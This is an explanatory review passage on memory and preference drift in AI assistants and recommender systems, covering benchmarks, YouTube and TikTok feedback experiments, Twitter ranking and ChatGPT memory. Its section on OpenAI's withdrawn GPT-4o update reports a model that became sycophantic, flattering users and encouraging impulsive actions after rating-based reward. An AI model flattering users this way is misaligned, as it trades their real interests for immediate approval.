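In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read a user's history and current request and write a short list of beliefs. Each belief has a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it covers and a status. The status can be active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B in the results below, then answers from the list.

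| What the model saw | Personalised questions: correct | Tool tasks: average reward | Tool tasks: solved in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6% | 0.090 | 1.8% |
| Best other compact memory on each measure | 48.9% | 0.314 | 10.0% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 0.329 | 13.1% |
| Full history | 56.9% | 0.338 | 13.0% |

HabitusMem scored higher than the other compact memories on these measures, but mostly slightly lower than the full history. The exception was when the model had to write its own answer instead of choosing one, where HabitusMem scored 0.326 and the full history scored 0.227.

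The final training stage took 76 GPU-hours. In use, the answering model reads about 500 tokens instead of 32,000, but whenever the history or the request changes, the smaller model has to write new beliefs, which takes about 17 seconds of GPU time per request.

HabitusMem's advantage seems to come mainly from picking out what matters for the current request, and little of it from tracking change. Hiding the request from the belief writer lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, while training the writer without the evidence, scope and status labels lowered it by only 1.3. Leaving out the training examples in which beliefs change raised accuracy slightly with Qwen and lowered it slightly with DeepSeek.

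Smaller tests, with ten invented histories per condition, examined the labels directly. When a later preference had superseded an earlier one, both answering models were right nine times out of ten. When the user had retracted a preference, Qwen was right once and DeepSeek twice, although the belief list marked the retraction every time. If Nora asked her assistant to stop considering her diet, a note saying so might remind the model of her diet. Deleting the preference might work better, but these tests didn't include deletion. Lu and colleagues argue that a model needs the retracted preference to recognise it when it is worded differently, and they describe one case in which this worked.

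### Preferences carried into the wrong context

Scope matters most for preferences about how an assistant should behave, because people often want different things at work and at home. MemPABench, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Why Bother Me Again?*, has four simulated users modelled on television characters. Each has 14 kinds of preference, such as how much the assistant should do without asking, with separate settings for work and personal life. An assistant has to learn these settings from each user's reactions over 99 sessions, which cover four simulated months. Five of the settings change during that time.

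The researchers tested four language models with each memory system. "Both contexts" covers preferences that differ between work and home, and counts only cases where the assistant chose correctly in both. "Before and after" covers settings that changed, and counts only cases where the assistant chose correctly both before and after the change.

| Memory | All settings | Both contexts | Before and after |
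|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search over raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Random choice would get 45.2% of all settings right. File memory, in which a model condenses old conversations into a document that the assistant reads in full, was the only system that clearly helped. It more than doubled success on changed preferences, but in 26.9% of the pairs that differed between contexts, the assistant used one context's setting in the other. For example, one user asked in a personal session to handle one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and three of the four models then followed it at work, where the user wanted something else. These results rest on only 18 differing pairs and 20 changes, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

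The other three memories failed earlier, at retrieval. They supplied a relevant preference in 7 of 334 sampled cases, compared with 60 of 111 for file memory. Their searches returned events from earlier sessions but left out the user's complaints about how the assistant had behaved. The three memories added at most 4,000 tokens to each prompt, whereas file memory added the whole document.

*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) reports a similar advantage for condensed memory. For one user whose food preferences drifted, an agent received 0.18 more reward with a summary maintained by a language model than with retrieved records, mainly because the search failed to find relevant entries.

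An assistant can misapply a preference that hasn't changed, and a memory that tracks dates perfectly would not correct this. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested models on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same request and stored preference, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one. Models kept applying it in both, even with a stricter prompt.

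### When forgetting is safer than remembering

Deleting an entry is worthwhile if it is sufficiently likely to be outdated. Let p be that probability, K the harm from keeping an outdated entry and D the harm from deleting a valid one. Deletion is then better when

p × K > (1 − p) × D.

If wrongly deleting an entry does three times as much harm as wrongly keeping one, an assistant should delete it only when the probability that it is outdated exceeds 75%. Wrongly deleting a record of a food allergy would do so much harm that the assistant should almost never delete it without asking.

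In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) measured how this trade-off depends on the accuracy of the labels that mark entries as current or outdated. With perfect labels, deleting outdated entries raised accuracy by 19 to 23 points compared with showing the model every entry. With about half the labels wrong, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 points. The two approaches were equally accurate when between 67% and 76% of the labels were right, depending on the model. The experiment used invented facts and random label errors, so these thresholds may not apply to real preferences.

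The type of error also mattered. In a test on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a 20% error rate, filtering still gained 18 points when the errors left outdated entries in memory, but only 4.7 points when they deleted current ones. When every entry was kept and only labelled, the model scored 11.8 points lower with the least accurate labels than with no labels, because the wrong labels misled it.

Vinayaka also tried using 102 practice questions to choose between deletion and no deletion. This scored 65.5% on new questions, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting. Developers could run such a check across many users, but they rarely have practice questions with known answers for a single user.

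Sun and He measured how often their audit discards information that still holds. The earlier version wrongly treated current facts as outdated in 5% to 58% of cases, depending on the type of test. The full version reduced this to between 0% and 5%, while catching 87.5% of real changes. It made unnecessary repairs to 7 of 237 answers, or about 3%.

Even a 3% rate of unneeded repairs can be too high if changes are rare. If 20 of 1,000 requests involve something that has changed, then at these rates the audit would catch about 18 of them and make about 29 unneeded repairs. Needed repairs outnumber unneeded ones only when more than about 3% of requests involve a change.

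*PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which draws on records of real online behaviour, points out the further difficulty that a sudden burst of interest can be a passing need or the start of a lasting one. In its test of whether assistants stop using short-term preferences that have expired, the best system scored 79.9% but had an outdated rate of 25.7%.

### Asking the user

An assistant that can't tell whether a preference has changed could ask the user. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tested whether models do this when they should. Each of 70 items described something an assistant had learned and a later situation in which it might matter. The model had to choose whether to store the information permanently, use it only this once, check an outside source or ask the user. Asking was right for 12 items. Depending on the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to ask in half to two-thirds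 of these, and Qwen3.5-9B in none to a third. When the models had to select a tool instead of naming an action, Gemma4-E4B never asked, and it wrongly stored information permanently in 49% of the 70 items.

StateAuditor had the opposite problem. It rewrote 80% of answers that involved no change, mostly to add a question. Depending on which language model judged them, 56% to 94% of the added questions were unnecessary and 10% to 42% were intrusive. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3% of these answers and scored 72.3% on STALE, compared with 73.6% for the version that also added questions. Sun and He recommend leaving questions out wherever unnecessary ones are a significant drawback. But STALE scores a single response, so the user never gets to answer, and the score excludes most of a question's potential benefit.

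Evidence from real users suggests that asking can be worthwhile for some of them. *DRACULA* (2026) asked people to choose which actions an AI research agent should take when writing a report, and to choose again five months later. Their new choices predicted their original ones with a score of 0.672 out of 1, about the same as GPT-5's score from their history (0.664). Scores for individual users ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. Some of the differences were real changes in preference, as with one user who no longer wanted a certain analysis because they were now "interested in solutions, not new insights". Asking is much more useful for users at the bottom of this range than for those at the top, whose old choices are nearly always still right.

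Whether the assistant should ask about an old preference also depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the preference is wrong, L the harm from a mistake and q the burden of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when p × L > q. If Nora needs a minute to correct a bad dinner suggestion and ten seconds to answer a question, it should ask only when p is above one in six. Even a 1% chance of error could justify a question before the assistant buys a nonrefundable flight. Li, Yao and Zheng assume that a wrong permanent record is worse than an unnecessary question, but they didn't measure how bad either is.

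## Evidence from recommender systems and assistants in use

In many products, people can report a change of mind without being prompted. YouTube, for example, has buttons for rejecting a video or a whole channel. A person who presses one states a current preference to a system that works largely by predicting what people will watch.

### Rejecting videos on YouTube

Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested these buttons with 22,722 volunteers in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the extension randomly assigned people to groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history", while in the control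 group it sent nothing. Research assistants then reviewed about 40,000 pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation, and counted the recommendation as bad if the two were too similar.

Mozilla reported that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing the video from the watch history 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. Only about 2.3% of pairs in the control group were bad recommendations. If the percentages held for all pairs, "Don't recommend channel" would cut bad recommendations from 23 in 1,000 to 13, and "not interested" would cut them to about 20. These estimates are rough, because the research assistants mostly judged pairs that a similarity model had picked out as likely to be bad.

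In *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, Bonggolto quotes a YouTube spokesperson who objected that the study failed to "take into account how our systems actually work". A more specific problem with the measure is that the assistants judged whether two videos were similar, but only the user knew how much they had meant to reject. For example, someone who turns down one list of scary film endings may be happy to see another.

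Simulated users got much better results from the same button. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had automated accounts watch 40 videos on a political or antireligious topic and then try to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "not interested" on successive recommendations removed an average of 88% of the unwanted videos from the homepage. No method significantly reduced them in the list YouTube shows beside a playing video.

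The automated accounts rejected the topic every time they saw it on the homepage and never went back to watching it. Real people press a button occasionally and may keep watching similar videos, which gives YouTube contradictory evidence. Mozilla's figures also covered recommendations shown beside a playing video, where the buttons worked less well. The two results are therefore compatible. The button seems to work much better when a person's behaviour agrees with it than when their behaviour contradicts it.

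Mozilla's results are more likely due to a proxy that gives stated preferences too little weight than to slow updating. If YouTube's model had only needed time to absorb the feedback, the buttons should have become more effective over the following weeks, but their effect was about the same within a week as after more than four weeks. Many of the rejections may not have involved a change of preference, since people also reject videos they never wanted.

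YouTube also receives fewer of these statements than it could. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults and found that 44% didn't know the "not interested" button existed. Mozilla's one-click button roughly doubled how often people gave feedback, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers left out the heaviest users of the controls.

### A change of mind on TikTok

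Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how TikTok's feed responds when a user clearly loses interest in a topic. Their automated accounts first showed an interest in one topic by watching every video about it and skipping everything else. The researchers then copied these accounts by creating new ones and replaying the same viewing histories on them. Because the copies shared a history, the researchers could have one lose interest while another carried on, then compare their feeds.

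In a first test on TikTok, 30.5% of the next 200 videos shown to account copies that kept watching cooking videos were about cooking. The share was 16% for copies that skipped cooking videos and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested", which was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history. So TikTok can adapt to a stated change within about 200 videos if the user finds the button, which is in the share menu or appears after a long press.

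The researchers then ran the experiment five times for each of three topics. After rejecting the topic for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if such an account then saw significantly more of the topic than its twin, which kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Share of feed with no interest shown | Share after showing interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
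|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button may have done better here partly because an account that had used it saw few videos on the topic, and so had few chances to start watching them again.

A relapse shows that TikTok's model quickly follows recent behaviour, so it isn't evidence of a stale model. Whether it is a failure depends on what the person wants. Someone who returns to cooking videos has probably just regained an interest. A person trying to stop gambling who rejected betting videos and then watched them again would behave the same way on TikTok, but they are in the same position as Alice with her fast food. For them, the failure comes from using watching as a proxy for wanting. The experiment can't show any influence on preferences, because the accounts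 were run by scripts and had no preferences.

### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Twitter (now X) users wanted the tweets its ranking algorithm chose for them. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

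Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. Overall, users liked the tweets it selected very slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it selected less than the political tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it selected also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

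This is the clearest case of a wrong proxy. Participants gave their opinions soon after the algorithm had picked the tweets, so their preferences had little time to change. The algorithm's predictions relied on earlier behaviour, some of which may have been out of date. But an outdated model would presumably choose badly on other subjects too, and participants didn't prefer the recent tweets overall.

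The chronological feed isn't a neutral record of current preferences either, because it depends on accounts that people may have chosen to follow years earlier. Milli and colleagues point out that the algorithm also influences these choices, since people tend to follow accounts it has shown them. Their study took place at one point in time, so it can't measure how much the algorithm had already shaped whom people followed.

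They also simulated a feed that ranked the same 20 or so tweets by users' own answers. This feed contained less anger and partisan content, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences would therefore correct the proxy but might not make the feed less one-sided.

### Drift in recommender data

Most published figures on recommender systems measure something other than drift in people's preferences. The companies that run these systems do have years of records on the same people, which should be ideal for measuring drift.

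*Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (2025) comes closest to measuring how quickly users' tastes change. Many recommenders represent each user by an embedding, a list of numbers that places them in a space of tastes. Retraining the model gives that space new axes, so embeddings from different dates aren't directly comparable. On one company's data, the average similarity between a user's embeddings two weeks apart was 0.013, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Taken literally, this would mean that everyone's tastes had changed completely. With the axes aligned, the similarity was 0.82 after two weeks and 0.75 after four.

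The method for separating noise from drift in repeated surveys gives a rough reading of these numbers. For embeddings scaled to the same length,

average squared change = 2 × (1 − average similarity),

which is 0.36 after two weeks and 0.50 after four. Suppose retraining adds a fixed amount of noise and drift adds the same amount every two weeks. Drift then contributes 0.14 every two weeks and noise contributes 0.22, so drift makes up 39% of the change after two weeks and 56% after four. Two measurements can't test these assumptions. An embedding also reflects what the system chose to show the user, so this "drift" may include the system's own influence.

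Written profiles appear much steadier. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes a large recommender that summarises each user's tastes in words. The similarity between a user's old and new profiles was 0.954 after three days and 0.955 after seven. But about 95% of the data used to write the profiles was unchanged, so the result mainly shows that the system writes similar summaries from similar data. The paper leaves the question of how profiles respond to real changes in preference for future work.

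Other studies measure change in the content or in the population of users. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) reports that the mix of items and active users on an industrial platform moved steadily further from the first day's mix. This could happen even if nobody's tastes changed, because new items and new users keep arriving. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that a filter for outdated items cut user complaints about staleness by 54.9% over two years in Google Discover, a personalised feed. Such complaints may not reflect a change in preferences, since a reader who complains about a preview of last week's match probably still likes football.

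*MEMOIR* (2026) uses Amazon reviews to measure change in individual users. Its score combines shifts between product categories, variation in a person's average rating, and the share of items that are new to them. The quarter of users with the highest scores are labelled "high drift", even if they changed little. A high score may also reflect new needs rather than new tastes, as when someone reviews a tent one year and a baby's cot the next.

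Some lag is deliberate. *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) describes a production system that estimates lasting preferences from a delayed window of data, while a separate model handles what the user wants at the moment. The delay makes the system more stable but slower to recognise a lasting change.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Fresh data doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

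According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had rewarded some of the same reactions, so good results were weak evidence that the model was serving people well. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

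In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The case looks like overoptimisation of a poor proxy, because a person can want sound advice throughout and still reward flattery, which pleases them immediately but serves them badly later. OpenAI's description could also fit preference drift, but that is a less simple explanation.

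OpenAI's release checks, though, had fallen behind the way people used ChatGPT. OpenAI says that people had started using it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and its release process had no test for sycophancy. Neither statement gives evidence on whether the model changed what its users wanted, and a few days of use would be a short time to detect such a change.

OpenAI responded by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce answers that please users only briefly, but it could also create an incentive to influence users' preferences.

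### Controls over an assistant's memory

Users of an assistant with a memory can sometimes correct an old preference directly. ChatGPT now shows them an editable summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary is incomplete. Below an answer, ChatGPT may also list sources it used, such as an old chat or a connected email, but this list can be incomplete too. A user can therefore check the whole summary and still miss the outdated preference that is causing a problem.

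Hiding a preference also doesn't delete it. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but leaves the source in place. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat. To remove something fully, the user has to delete it everywhere it appears, including files and connected apps. Nora, the vegetarian who started eating fish, might have dozens of old chats about vegetarian dinners, so she would do better to tell ChatGPT about the change than to find and delete them all.

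The help page describes ways to correct and delete memories but no way to give one an expiry date. Instead, ChatGPT revises its memory automatically. In June 2026, OpenAI said that the older system relied on users to update it and could hold contradictory notes. Its example, quoted by the technology site Thurrott, was "I'm training for a marathon" alongside "I sprained my ankle". As with the cyclist who broke a leg, the marathon note probably still describes something the user wants.

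OpenAI's internal tests suggest that the automatic revision helps. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, the score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and the score for following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. But none of OpenAI's test examples involves a change of mind, so the scores are a poor guide to how ChatGPT would handle Nora.

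Stored preferences matter more when an assistant acts without a new request. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are personal agents that take on what OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* calls "ongoing responsibilities". A Dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers about the user. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the user decides what the Dot may do alone and can pause it at any time. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval.

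Requiring the user's approval prevents only some of the mistakes that outdated preferences cause. If a Dot tries to buy something its user no longer wants, the user can refuse. But in one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot watches for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. If the user gets a raise and would now pay more, the Dot may keep leaving out apartments they would like, and there is no purchase to refuse. Illingworth's scraper failed in this way for months. For standing tasks like these, occasionally asking users whether their criteria still hold would catch mistakes that approvals can't.

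### What usage data leave out

Platforms rarely record what people currently want. Milli and colleagues note that platforms get little data from surveys and buttons like "Do not recommend", so they still rank mainly for engagement. Without a separate record of current preferences, a company can see that someone is clicking less but can't tell whether their tastes have changed, the content has got worse or they are busy.

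Badly served users may also leave, which can make a system look better than it is. Suppose 100 people use an assistant and 30 of them have changed their preferences. If 40% of those 30 and 80% of the other 70 are satisfied, overall satisfaction is 68%. If a random half of the 30 then leave, satisfaction among the remaining 85 rises to about 73%, although the assistant hasn't improved for anyone.

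Outside researchers have little access to the data that would show whether a system has fallen behind its users' preferences. Mozilla needed thousands of volunteers to install an extension, and Kaplan and colleagues had to work out how TikTok's app encodes its messages. Both could see what the systems recommended but not what the systems had inferred about a user.

A company could separate the three causes with experiments on users who agreed to take part. It would regularly ask them what they want, and keep surveying those who left the service. Comparing a frequently retrained model with an older one would show the harm from stale data. Comparing an engagement target with a stated-preference target, using equally recent data, would show the harm from the proxy. To detect whether recommendations influence preferences, the company would also need a group that used the service without personalised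 recommendations for months.
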